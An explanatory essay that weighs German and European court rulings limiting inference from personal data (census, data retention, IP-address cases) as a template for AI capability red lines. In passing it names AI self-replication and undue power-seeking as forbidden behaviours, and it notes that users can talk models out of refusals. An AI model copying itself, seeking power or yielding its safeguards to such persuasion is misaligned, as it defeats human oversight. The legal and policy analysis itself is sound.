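# Constitutional limits on inference as a model for AI capability red lines

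## Courts, inferences and AI red lines: the terms of the comparison

Constitutional limits on inference are rules about what a state may conclude about people from data it already holds. Courts in Germany and at the European level have developed them since 1969, in cases about censuses, telephone records, airline passenger data and police analysis software. A capability red line, a much newer idea from AI governance, is a rule that nobody may build or release an AI system with a stated capability, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

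Lawyers and AI researchers have mostly discussed constitutional limits on inference and AI capability red lines separately. But both kinds of rule apply before anyone has come to harm, because of what somebody could do with a tool or a store of data. No court appears to have decided whether the courts' reasoning about inference can therefore serve as a template for capability red lines on frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

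### Three courts and the texts they apply

A constitutional court checks laws and official acts against a constitution. It can strike down a law that parliament passed by a proper majority if that law restricts a fundamental right without good enough reason, but it has no say on whether a law is wise. Lawyers call a state act that restricts a fundamental right an interference. An interference needs a legal basis and a justification, and many interferences, such as requiring people to file a tax return, are lawful.

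Germany's constitution is the Basic Law of 1949, which the Federal Constitutional Court applies. People who believe that the state has violated their fundamental rights can bring a constitutional complaint there, usually after the ordinary courts have turned them down. A complaint aimed directly at a statute can proceed only if the law affects the complainant "individually, presently and directly" (Federal Constitutional Court, *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, 1983). That judgment upheld the questionnaire for a national census but voided the clauses that let statistics offices pass answers on to other authorities. The Basic Law has no article on data protection, but the court derived a right to informational self-determination from the guarantees of dignity and free development of the personality. This is the right to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of one's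 own personal data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, applies the EU's own list of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 7 protects private life and Article 8 protects personal data. Many of the surveillance cases reach the court because national judges doubt that a law is compatible with the Charter and refer questions about it. The court can declare EU legislation invalid, and national judges must set aside a national law that conflicts with EU law. But the Charter binds member states only in situations that EU law governs, and the Federal Constitutional Court has reminded the Luxembourg judges of this limit.

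The European Convention on Human Rights is older than the Charter and covers more countries. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and whose 46 member states include the United Kingdom and Turkey. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints from individuals who have exhausted the courts in their own country. It decides whether a state has breached the Convention, and privacy cases mostly concern Article 8 on private life. A state that loses must remedy the breach, but the court cannot void a law itself.

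One surveillance law can come before all three courts, so judges must decide which legal text applies. The Federal Constitutional Court (2020) reviewed a data-mining power in Germany's counter-terrorism database law under the Basic Law only after establishing that EU law did not settle the matter. All three courts mainly judge what states do, which makes the comparison with frontier AI awkward because companies build it. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, which are not subject to any of these courts.

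### The proportionality test

Most of the rulings depend on a proportionality test, which has four steps in German law. A hypothetical case illustrates them. Many German towns tax dogs. Suppose one town loses money because owners do not register their dogs, and a new law lets its tax office collect every resident's supermarket loyalty-card records and search them for dog food purchases.

1. The law must have a legitimate aim. Collecting a tax that people owe is one.
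2. The measure must be suitable, which means only that it helps. People who buy dog food every week tend to have a dog, so the law passes.
3. It must be necessary: no milder means may work equally well. Reminder letters are milder, but the town can show that owners ignore them. The law passes again.
4. It must be proportionate in the strict sense, so that the burden on people is not out of proportion to the benefit. Here the law fails. The office would hold the shopping of a whole town, including signs of illness, drinking habits and religious diets, mostly about people without a dog, in order to recover a modest tax.

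The town could try again with a law that covered only households where a neighbour had reported an unregistered dog, and that gave the office a yes or no instead of the receipts. That law might well pass the fourth step. Real laws often fail only at this step. The police-software laws described in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) passed the first three steps but failed the fourth because they lacked a strict enough threshold for interference, meaning the facts that must exist before an authority may use a power.

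The Luxembourg court uses much the same steps and adds that no law may take away the essence of a right. The Strasbourg court combines most of the test into one question, whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society", and gives governments some discretion in answering it.

A few prohibitions are never weighed against other interests. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper on legal rights for AI systems, lists those on genocide, slavery and torture among the norms that bind states even in emergencies. This matters for AI red lines because their advocates want them to be non-negotiable, while the outcome of a proportionality test depends by design on the circumstances.

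### What an inference is

An inference is a conclusion about a person drawn from data that do not state it. A phone company's call records contain numbers, times and durations, but nothing about anyone's health. But if a customer called a cancer clinic six times in two weeks, someone reading the records can conclude that the customer is probably ill. That conclusion may be wrong, because the customer may be arranging a parent's treatment or selling supplies to the clinic. A wrong guess can still do damage if an employer or an insurer acts on it. A forbidden inference is one that the law bars an actor from drawing, either always or until stated conditions are met.

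Data protection statutes handle inference badly when they sort data at collection into sensitive kinds, such as medical records, and harmless ones, such as keystrokes. *From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) points out that typing rhythm, word choice and location, each harmless alone, can together reveal highly sensitive facts, and that the law often legitimises the collection but regulates the later inference only weakly. The court rulings are of interest partly because some of them deal directly with the inference.

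*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) disputes the popular claim that AI can infer nearly any information from nearly any data, and argues against giving up on regulation because of it. If the claim were true, a rule against any particular inference would be pointless. Courts and regulators therefore have to ask what a given system can infer from given data, and how reliably.

### Five things a rule can prohibit

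The call records can also show how many different points a prohibition can attach to.

| What the rule attaches to | An example with the call records |
| --- | --- |
| The stored data | Phone companies may not keep call records once the bill is paid. |
| The method of analysis | Police may look up a known number but may not run self-learning software over the records. |
| The conclusion drawn | No authority may work out from the records whether a caller is ill. |
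| The use made of it | Investigators may rely on the conclusion in a murder case; an employer may not rely on it at all. |
| The capability of the system | Nobody may build or release a system that can predict illness from call records. |

The courts have dealt mainly with the first four. Rulings on data retention limit what companies must store for the state. The EU court's passenger-data ruling limits the method. Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that the judges found the directive on airline passenger records incompatible with self-learning algorithms as long as humans cannot follow the output. In the police-software case, the Federal Constitutional Court considered the data, the methods, the new intelligence they could yield and the rules on its use, and counted a limit on one of them in favour of the law as a whole. None of these rulings made it illegal to own the software, so if a legislature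 wrote a narrower law, the police could use the same program again.

A capability red line leaves no such way back. A capability here is what an AI system can do when someone tries hard to get it to, whether or not anyone ever uses it that way. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) issued in March 2024, has the typical wording: no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" without people's explicit approval and help. The statement also limits behaviour, saying that no system should "take actions" to increase its power unduly. A model's behaviour may not show what it is capable of. A model that refuses to help with a weapon still has the capability if a determined user can talk it out of the refusal.

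The choice between the fourth and fifth rows of the table has practical consequences. Schwab and colleagues note that a regulator can test for a capability before release, whereas a ban on a use or an outcome can be enforced only after someone has broken it. For irreversible harms, that is a strong reason to prefer a capability ban. However, such a ban also takes the system away from people with good reasons to use it, such as a hospital that wants to detect illness early.

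Red lines on capabilities also face a technical objection. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) found that models trained for simple tasks also learned to recognise race and identity, which the tasks did not require, and that attempts to censor these traits failed. This suggests it may be impossible to build a model that can tell the gender of a face but not its race. The paper recommends regulating how people apply models and accepting that the models may still recognise these traits. The experiments dealt with personal attributes, so they prove nothing about knowledge of weapons or hacking, but anyone who proposes to forbid a capability has to show that developers can leave it out.

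### Why anyone asks

The practical reason for the comparison is that campaigners want red lines soon and have little existing law to base them on. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from November 2025, calls for legislative and treaty text that policymakers could introduce immediately.

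Existing rules give the drafters little help. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions in the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States or China. Ninety address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only a fifth of the capability prohibitions are binding, compared with about half of those on use. They also found that prohibitions were most concentrated where a domestic legal tradition, such as criminal law or online safety regulation, already provided a means of imposing them.

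Constitutional case law on inference might be another such vehicle. It contains half a century of argument about when the mere power to find something out is dangerous enough to need limits in advance. The survey left it out because its method excludes court rulings. The comparison is open to doubt, however, because the rulings protect people from conclusions about themselves, and a model that can design a pathogen need not draw any conclusion about anyone.

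### Who has drawn the comparison before

Nobody seems to have drawn it in full. Several authors have covered part of the distance.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, come closest. Purpose limitation is the rule that data may be used only for the purpose that justified collecting them, unless a new legal basis allows more. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to extend it to trained models. In their example, a university hospital trains a model on volunteers' voice recordings to predict psychiatric diagnoses. Because the model contains only anonymous data, EU data protection law does not restrict the hospital from passing it to an insurer, which can then use it on people who call its hotline. Their rule would allow developers to train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which the data were originally collected.

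Their argument goes further than the rule. They write that creating such a model creates a capability to derive intimate facts about people who were never in the training data, and that the law should control that power before anyone exercises it. This is very nearly the premise of a capability red line. The conclusion is milder, since the hospital keeps its model and may still use it for medical care. The capability is also still an ability to infer things about people.

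Poscher (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection*, supports the same conclusion with constitutional theory. Fundamental rights normally protect only against actual infringements, so nobody can go to court merely because police practices make it more likely that officers will someday break up a demonstration. Poscher argues that data protection is the exception because it already guards against the abstract danger that someone will misuse the data. Poscher therefore wants lawyers to examine how an AI system behaves in its setting and which rights it endangers, without tracing every step of the processing. Poscher does not propose banning any capability, and thinks the law should tolerate everyday digital risks much as it tolerates the risk that a healthy tree will fall in a storm.

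Others have applied informational self-determination to AI inferences without asking about red lines. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) raised the possibility that people who support the German version of this right might want a say in how trained models "read" them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) relies on the Indian Supreme Court's version. In its example, a borrower gives her name and address for a loan, and an AI agent infers from them that she is a woman in a small town. The paper argues that this unsolicited inference is unlawful even before any question of discrimination arises, though it describes this position as untested. An earlier ethics paper on the limits of research and publication, *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), did ask whether some systems that detect sensitive traits, such as software that guesses sexual orientation, should go unpublished.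 It distinguished between forbidding knowledge of the system and forbidding its output.

Writers who start from catastrophic risk tend to rely on other rights. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) derives a duty of states to regulate AI development from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is irreversible. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes a fixed boundary to protect human dignity and fundamental rights, but the boundary applies to what an AI system does outside its authority, so a system that could cross it but never did would comply.

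## Why harmless facts can make a forbidden profile

The German case law on inference begins with the microcensus, a compulsory survey about work, family and living conditions. Between 1956 and 1962, West German statisticians questioned one per cent of the population every year, and smaller samples in between. A woman in Bavaria refused to answer the survey's 60 questions, and the district office fined her 100 marks. The local court that heard her case asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the state could require her to disclose where she had gone on holiday, how she had travelled and what kind of lodging she had used.

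The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969) held that the state could ask people about their holidays, but it also set an outer limit. The state would violate human dignity if it claimed the power to register and catalogue a person's whole personality by compulsion, even in an anonymous survey, because it would be treating the person as a thing. German law never weighs dignity against other interests, so no purpose could justify such a catalogue. The full German text of the order, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Mikrozensus* (1969), adds that everyone needs an "inner space" to withdraw into. Officials can intrude on it merely by looking, because the pressure of other people's attention can stop a person from developing freely.

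The holiday questions fell well short of that limit. The court found that they did not touch matters that are secret by nature. Officials could have discovered the destination and the lodging without a questionnaire, though with much more effort. The judges also relied on anonymity, since the statisticians could not publish individual answers or pass them to the tax office.

The decision's test does not fit its limit well, because the limit concerns the whole picture of a person, while the test covers only how intimate one group of questions is. A long list of unremarkable questions could pass the test one by one and still add up to the catalogue. The point that officials could have found out the answers anyway, with more effort, is also unconvincing once a computer removes that effort.

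### The census judgment of 1983

The Census Act of 25 March 1982 provided for a count of everybody instead of a sample. Parliament passed it unanimously, according to the notes in freiheitsfoo's *Census Act, BVerfGE 65, 1* (2013), an English edition of the judgment from a German non-profit group. Census takers were to hand out questionnaires from 18 April 1983. Many Germans were alarmed, and *Privacy Law and History* (2013), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions the spread of large-scale data processing and lingering memories of how the Nazi state had used census records. The court suspended the census five days before it was due to start and gave judgment on 15 December.

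The Act required each person's name, address, sex, date of birth, marital status, nationality and membership of a religious community. People also had to state their main source of income, their qualifications, where they worked and for how many hours, and how they got there and how long it took. Further questions covered the home's size, heating, room use and monthly rent. Businesses had to report staff numbers and total wages. Apart from religion, little of this was intimate, and most of it would probably have passed the 1969 test.

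The Federal Constitutional Court held that information must be judged by how the state can use it, not by its kind alone. That use depends on the purpose of collecting the information and on the technical means of processing and linking it. Clerks once had to pull paper files by hand, but a computer can keep a fact indefinitely, retrieve it in seconds from any distance and compare it with other collections. Linking separate data can produce a personality profile, which is a picture of someone's character, habits or relationships. The person concerned has little control over whether the profile is accurate or who uses it. Because linking can make a trivial fact important, the court concluded that under automatic processing no data are insignificant any longer.

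The court then described a harm that can occur even if nobody ever opens the profile. People who cannot tell what others know about them find it hard to plan and decide freely, and someone who worries that unusual behaviour will be permanently recorded will try not to stand out. The judges gave the example of a person who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration or joins a citizens' initiative, and who may therefore stay at home and give up a freedom that the Basic Law guarantees. If enough people hold back, this also harms those who never worried about their own privacy, because a democracy depends on citizens who act and take part.

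### Five records about one person

An invented case shows how the linking works. Nora Brandt is 38, and five public bodies each hold one record about her.

| Record | On its own | Joined to the rows above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil register: she lives with her husband and son in a village 40 kilometres from town. | An ordinary family | |
| Housing survey: since February she has also rented a one-room flat in town. | Many people rent a second place for work. | The flat is too small for the family. |
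| Commuting survey: she cycles to work in ten minutes. | A detail for traffic planners | She sleeps in town on working days. |
| School office: her sister has replaced her husband as the son's emergency contact. | Routine paperwork | The change involves her husband as well as her job. |
| Public library: she has borrowed a guide to family law. | Anyone might do so. | She is preparing for a divorce. |

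No record mentions trouble in the marriage, and each office had a good reason to make its own entry. Only someone who has several of the records can conclude that the marriage is in trouble. That conclusion may be wrong, since Brandt may have taken the flat because of early shifts and borrowed the book for a friend, but she cannot correct it because she does not know about it.

The first three records resemble what the census collected, and together suggest little more than that a woman was tired of commuting. The other two, from the school and the library, point to a divorce. The court relied on much the same distinction in its ruling on the Census Act.

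### What the court upheld and what it voided

The court upheld the census questions on population, work, housing and workplaces. It found that officials could not build personality profiles from the answers, even by combining them with data the statistics offices already held. It would have ruled differently if officials could have linked the answers to other authorities' records, some of them sensitive, or if a uniform personal identification number had made such links possible.

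Parliament also had to add safeguards before the census could go ahead. People had to receive written notice of their rights. Statistics offices had to store names and other identifiers separately from the answers and delete them as early as possible. Census takers could not work close to their homes. The safeguards also had to ensure that the questionnaire included only questions the statute allowed.

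The court held three transfer clauses void. One let municipalities compare census answers with the civil registers and correct the registers. Another let statistics offices pass individual records, without names, to federal and state authorities and other bodies. The third let municipalities receive such records for planning and environmental protection. The court upheld a fourth clause, which allowed records without names or addresses to be transferred to researchers, and rejected the rest of the complaints.

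The court objected to the transfers because they mixed two uses of data that it wanted to keep apart. Statisticians may collect data for many purposes and keep them for uses that nobody can yet name, because the state cannot plan otherwise. In return, they must keep the answers confidential and anonymize them as soon as they can. An authority that makes decisions about individuals, however, may collect and keep data only for a purpose that a statute defines precisely. Later police cases refined this requirement.

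The separation works as a barrier to inference because it keeps the linked data away from anyone with a reason to use them against a particular person. The statistics office temporarily has Brandt's name and answers, but it makes no decisions about her. The school and the tax office do make decisions about her, but each has only its own records. If either needs population figures, the statistics office can supply them in a form that no longer refers to her. Removing the names alone would not be enough. The court noted that the nameless records in the second clause contained so much other information that an official could easily have worked out whose they were.

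The judges also had a practical argument for the barrier. A census is useful only if people answer truthfully, and people who expect their answers to reach other offices have a reason to lie.

The clause on civil registers is the most useful of the three to compare with AI red lines. It would have let the town hall use Brandt's census form to correct her registered address. Registration offices had to share their data with other authorities, so nobody could foresee which authorities would learn that she had moved. Parliament had seen this danger and forbidden officials to use the information for measures against the person. The court held that this ban on harmful use did not make up for sharing the data in the first place. Advocates of capability red lines make a similar complaint about use bans. However, the court's remedy was far narrower than a capability ban. It stopped the transfer of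 census data between offices but let the statisticians keep their computers and a complete set of answers.

### Is it a property right, and does it cover everything?

A right to decide about "one's own data" sounds like ownership. Albers's *Conceptualising the Protected Interests in Data Protection Law* (2026) traces the idea to a 1972 report by Wilhelm Steinmüller and other German scholars, who followed the American writer Westin. Westin had defined privacy as a person's claim to decide what others learn about them. Poscher objects that data lack the exclusivity of property, since people hold and exchange facts about each other all the time. Brandt's emergency-contact record, for example, is also about her sister, her husband and her son.

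The court had partly anticipated this. It put "their" in quotation marks when it wrote of people's control over their data, and held that personal information reflects social reality and so cannot belong to one person alone. The state may therefore restrict the right for an overriding public interest, under a clear and proportionate statute. Poscher reports that the court has since used the ownership-like wording less and less. But lawyers still count every step of processing without consent as a separate interference, much as they would every unauthorised use of a car.

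In *Privacy as Property?*, Solove objects to data ownership for a different reason. People cannot put a sensible price on their data, because its value depends on what somebody will later combine it with. The court makes the same point about linking, and it is a reason against ownership. So the argument about profiles does not need the idea of property, and is probably stronger without it.

A harder objection to answer is that the right seems to cover everything if no data are trivial. Poscher once asked a university's alumni network for the addresses of the law faculty's graduates. The network refused because the graduates had not consented in writing, although Poscher could see no risk to any of them. Albers discusses the fear that data protection will become a "law of everything" if it applies whenever somebody might connect data to a person. She answers that data are only potential information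 and acquire meaning when somebody interprets them in a particular setting. The law therefore has to judge which connections are likely and which of them would harm an interest that deserves protection.

That answer makes the boundary more sensible but less predictable, because lawyers must forecast what people will do with data. The 1983 judgment supports another answer, that a right can apply very widely without prohibiting very much. The court applied the right to the questions on population, work, housing and workplaces and struck down none of them. The drawback is that people must justify even harmless exchanges, as the alumni network's refusal shows. A rule against AI capabilities could not follow the court's example so easily. A prohibition without exceptions has no later stage at which harmless cases can be allowed, so the rule would have to define the capability narrowly from the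 start.

### Does surveillance really deter people?

The judges cited no measurements showing that people hold back when they feel watched. Poscher notes that the judges borrowed the idea of a "chilling effect" from the US Supreme Court, which never accepted a right to data protection. According to an opinion article in Deseret News (2026), the Supreme Court treated such effects as speculative in two surveillance cases, *Laird* and *Clapper*.

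The German court held that a society in which citizens cannot tell who knows what about them is incompatible with informational self-determination. This is a judgement about what people are owed, so it does not depend on measurement. But the court's claim that people will avoid demonstrations is a prediction about behaviour, and researchers have since tested similar predictions.

The best-known tests compare behaviour before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The digital rights group EFF reports that views fell by about 30 per cent and then kept falling. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues review earlier research, including a study of 41 countries in which Google searches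 for personally and politically sensitive terms declined. Such comparisons cannot fully exclude other causes, but the news probably contributed to the declines.

The same review lists weak and null results. After Germany passed a law against online hate speech, a study of more than seven million Facebook comments found slightly more deletions and no other sign of self-censorship. In Hong Kong, a survey of 504 people found that the national security law had no direct effect on what respondents were willing to express. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by guarding their privacy, and they became more active in politics. An experiment with 500 Austrian students found that teaching them about data collection did not change their behaviour.

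Festic and colleagues then ran their own experiment, published in 2026. Over six weeks, 827 Swiss internet users received 19 prompts, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. At every prompt, they had a 70 per cent chance of randomly receiving a version that mentioned personal data tracking. One pair of articles dealt with abortion bans in American states. The ordinary version reported a new ban, and the other described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that somebody would use the data against them.

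After seeing the tracking versions, people felt less comfortable sharing an opinion online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information on the topic fell by 13 per cent, and the odds for disclosing something personal fell by 23 per cent. In a comparison between participants, those who had seen more tracking articles were less comfortable only with searching, but most had seen a similar number, so there was little variation to compare. The experiment is good evidence that a reminder of surveillance makes people a little more cautious at that moment. However, it mostly measured comfort and did not test the court's fear that people who expect officials to link their records will withdraw from public life.

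The best evidence here that surveillance does lasting damage to a society comes from East Germany. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020) compares areas where the Stasi, the secret police, employed more spies with areas where it employed fewer. It uses regional borders and features of the Stasi's administration to separate the effect of spying from other local differences. After reunification, people in areas where spying had been denser trusted each other and public institutions less, earned less and were more exposed to unemployment. But a census office in a democracy is much milder than a dictatorship's secret police.

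A United Nations study reported by Computer Weekly is closer to the court's example of the citizens' initiative. It covers activists and journalists in 84 states and describes how digital surveillance weakens the associations they belong to. All of them had already been targets of surveillance, so the study cannot show how many ordinary citizens avoid such groups for fear of being watched too.

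## Data retention: limits on storage because of what the data reveal

The census cases were about questions that officials asked people. In the 2000s, European governments also began to want the records that phones and computers generate whenever people use them. A data retention law requires telephone and internet companies to keep such records on all their customers for weeks or months, in case the police need them later. Most of these laws excluded the content of calls and messages, but German and European courts still restricted them because of what someone could infer from the remaining records.

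### Why call records can reveal more than calls

EU law calls these records traffic data and location data. Traffic data are what a network processes to carry or bill for a communication. For a phone call, they include both numbers, the time and the duration. For internet access, they include the customer's IP address, the number that identifies a connection at a given moment. Location data show where a device is, usually by the mobile phone mast it is using.

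If Nora Brandt, the woman in the invented census example, rang her sister and talked only about the weather, a police officer listening in would learn nothing about her marriage. But three months of her phone company's records would show long calls to a family lawyer, a call to a letting agency the next morning, a phone that stays in town every weeknight, and evening calls to her husband that stopped in March.

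People can watch their words, but they cannot make a call without leaving a record of the number, time and place. These records have a uniform format, so a computer can search those of a whole country, while somebody has to listen to a conversation or at least transcribe it. They cover both ends of each call, so a person who hardly uses a phone still turns up in the records of friends. The courts' argument concerns months of records taken together. In a single case, content can reveal far more, as when a suspect confesses to a friend.

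### Germany in 2010: storage allowed, the statute void

An EU directive of March 2006 required every member state to make companies store traffic and location data for between six months and two years. Germany chose six months. Its law covered landlines, mobile phones, text messages, email and internet access, but not the content of communications or the websites people visited. Thousands of people filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court.

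In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 2 March 2010* (2010), Germany's Bundesverfassungsgericht called the storage a particularly serious interference, on a scale without precedent in German law. The court said that automated analysis of the records could support conclusions about the content of conversations, down to intimate matters, and yield "conclusive personality and movement profiles of virtually all citizens". It also warned that someone who happens to be near a crime scene, or who gets a call from the wrong person at the wrong time, may have to explain themselves to the police.

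The court treated storage as serious because it made these uses possible, even before any official had requested a record. It also held the state responsible for storage by private companies, since the law required them to store the data.

Even so, the judges did not forbid storage. The 1983 census judgment had barred the state from collecting non-anonymous personal data for purposes it had not yet defined, but here a law could define the purposes. Many separate companies would hold the records, and the state would have no direct access to them. The records excluded the content of communications, and companies had to delete them after the retention period ended. The court considered six months a very long period and only just acceptable.

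The law was void because its safeguards were too weak. A new law would have to set particularly high standards of data security, because companies under cost pressure have little reason to pay for it. Police could request records only if specific facts pointed to a serious crime, or to a danger to life, limb, liberty or the existence of the state. For requests meant to prevent harm, they would need facts indicating what kind of incident was coming and who was involved. The judges acknowledged that this would prevent the intelligence services from obtaining records in many cases, but declined to relax the rule for them. Companies had to delete the records they had already stored for the authorities.

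The court was more lenient about IP addresses. If the police already have an address, such as one from a fraudulent web shop, they may ask the provider which customer was using it. The provider searches the stored records and returns a name. The law need not limit this indirect use to a list of serious crimes, because the police never see the records and cannot build a profile from them. The EU court drew a similar distinction fourteen years later.

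### The EU court's rulings from 2014 to 2022

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reviewed the directive itself in *Digital Rights Ireland*, which combined a case brought by the Irish civil liberties group of that name with an Austrian complaint joined by more than 11,000 people. On 8 April 2014 the CJEU declared the directive invalid. It found that the stored data, taken as a whole, "may allow very precise conclusions to be drawn concerning the private lives" of the people concerned, such as their daily habits, where they live, how they move about and whom they meet. Courts have used that phrase as the test in nearly every retention case since.

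The judges accepted that fighting serious crime is a legitimate aim and that stored records help. They struck down the directive because it went beyond what was strictly necessary. It covered everybody who used electronic communications, including people with no conceivable link to a crime and people bound by professional secrecy. It also let each state decide who could see the records and did not require a court or an independent body to approve access first.

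A government could still argue that fixing these faults, for instance with strict access rules, would make it lawful to store everyone's data, as the German judges had held. *Tele2 Sverige* settled the question on 21 December 2016. The day after the 2014 ruling, the telephone company Tele2 had told the Swedish regulator that it would stop storing records. The regulator ordered it to continue, because Swedish law still required six months of traffic and location data on every subscriber. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit general storage of this kind of data for fighting crime, even serious crime, because the data can be used to build a profile of a person that is no less sensitive than the content of communications. A state could order targeted storage, limited for example to people or places with some connection to serious crime.

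The CJEU went further than the German court by requiring the state to limit the record itself. The German court had accepted a record of everyone, provided the state seldom looked at it.

Governments then argued that the CJEU could not rule on national security, because the EU treaties leave it to the member states. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a ruling of 6 October 2020 on French and Belgian laws, the court rejected this argument for laws that impose duties on telecommunications companies. But it allowed a state facing a serious and genuine threat to national security, whether present or foreseeable, to order companies to store everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time. A court or an independent body must be able to review whether the threat exists. The ruling also allowed general storage of IP addresses to fight serious crime, and of subscribers' names and addresses to fight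 any crime.

*SpaceNet* tested whether a narrower data retention law would be lawful. After its earlier law was struck down in 2010, Germany passed a milder one in 2015. It required companies to store traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four, excluded email, and set strict conditions on access. The internet provider SpaceNet and Deutsche Telekom challenged it in court. On 20 September 2022 the CJEU held that the law still amounted to general storage, and that the data kept for these periods were enough to draw very precise conclusions about people's private lives. Strict access rules could not make up for this, because storing records and consulting them are separate interferences that each need their own justification. Germany's Federal Administrative Court accordingly ruled in August 2023 that the companies did not have to comply.

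This is close to the German court's 1983 holding that a ban on harmful use did not justify passing census data to the registration offices. Of all the case law, it also most resembles an argument for capability red lines. The judges assessed a store of data by what someone could infer from it, and they did not treat a promise of restraint as enough. The national security exception weakens the resemblance, because it lets a state with a grave enough reason keep records that it may not keep to catch murderers, while a red line is supposed to hold whatever the reason.

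### The French copyright case

The next case concerned a small offence. French copyright holders search peer-to-peer networks, where users share files directly with each other, for films and music offered unlawfully. They send the IP addresses involved to a public agency, long known as Hadopi and now part of the regulator Arcom. The agency asks the internet provider to identify the customer and sends that person a warning. It sends another warning after a second incident and can refer the case to a prosecutor after a third. The usual charge is negligent failure to secure the connection, which carries a fine of at most 1,500 euros.

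Under the 2020 ruling, this scheme seemed unlawful. According to *CJEU saved the HADOPI*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, the court had treated the storage of IP addresses as a serious interference because the addresses can be used to "track an internet user's complete clickstream", meaning the sequence of pages the person visits. Only fighting serious crime could justify that interference, and leaving a router unsecured is not a serious crime. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net challenged the French decree together with three associations of internet providers.

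The CJEU decided the case on 30 April 2024 as a full court of all its judges, which is very rare. It upheld the idea behind the French scheme, subject to conditions, and its reasoning has three steps.

1. An IP address by itself says little about a person. Storing it is a serious interference only if someone could combine it with other data and reach precise conclusions about private life.
2. A state can rule that combination out through the way companies store the data. If it does, the interference is no longer serious, and the fight against any criminal offence can justify it.
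3. When the agency asks for a name, it may do so without a judge's approval as long as the answer only identifies a suspect. If it wants to connect the name with the titles of the files, and the connection could reveal something like the person's politics or sexuality, a court or an independent body must agree beforehand.

The second step depends on a "genuinely watertight separation" of the categories of data, in the words of the ruling's operative part, published on EUR-Lex. The company must keep names, IP addresses, and other traffic and location data in separate systems. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* lists this complete separation among the requirements that national law must impose. The only link the company may make is between an IP address and a name, and it must leave the separation intact. An outside authority must check the arrangement regularly.

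In a hypothetical request, the agency gives Brandt's provider an IP address and a time, and the provider returns her name and postal address. It does not return her call records or the places where her phone has been, and nobody can search the three systems together to find out more about her. All the records still exist, but the barrier removes an opportunity to draw inferences from them. The requirement in 1983 that statistics offices store names apart from census answers had a similar effect.

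The judges also reasoned that an IP address may be the only lead when an offence is committed entirely online. If the police could never follow that lead, such offences would routinely go unpunished.

### What EU law now allows

*Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the result of these rulings as a system of graduated objectives and safeguards. The more the data can reveal, the more important the state's aim must be.

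| Data | Aim that can justify storage | Whose data, and on what condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscribers' names and addresses | Fighting any crime | Everyone's |
| IP addresses, with watertight separation | Fighting any crime | Everyone's, for no longer than strictly necessary |
| IP addresses, without that separation | Fighting serious crime, or protecting national security | Everyone's, for no longer than strictly necessary |
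| Other traffic and location data | Fighting serious crime | Only a targeted part, chosen by person, place, period or another objective criterion |
| Traffic and location data that a company already holds | Fighting serious crime, or protecting national security | Data relevant to a case, which an authority orders the company not to delete ("quick freeze") |
| Other traffic and location data | Protecting national security against a genuine and present or foreseeable threat | Everyone's, for a limited time, with review by a court or an independent body |

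The ranking also governs later use. If companies keep records for fighting serious crime, authorities may also use them to protect national security, but the police may not use records kept for national security to solve a crime, even a serious one.

### A retreat, or a rule about the inference?

The claimants saw the 2024 ruling as a defeat for privacy. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls it "a major U-turn" that lets the police link an identity to the content of a communication for petty purposes, without a judge's involvement. The group argues that governments ignored the earlier rulings for ten years until the court gave in.

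Academic critics make narrower objections. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that Maurer and Tuchtfeld think the court underrated the interference and neglected milder alternatives. Rojszczak argues that it paid too little attention to what authorities can combine and infer. This second criticism is hard to answer because the separation applies only to data held by the provider. Websites keep their own logs of the addresses that connect to them, and an authority that has obtained Brandt's name for one address could look for the same address in those logs.

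On another reading, the court kept its test and applied it more exactly. It had always objected to precise conclusions about private life, and it had restricted storage because storage made them possible. If a technical arrangement makes those conclusions impossible, the objection no longer applies. EDRi, which does not want more retention, describes the ruling as a clarification. On this reading, the ruling would set one of the few rules anywhere that restrict an inference directly and let the state keep the data as long as it cannot draw that inference.

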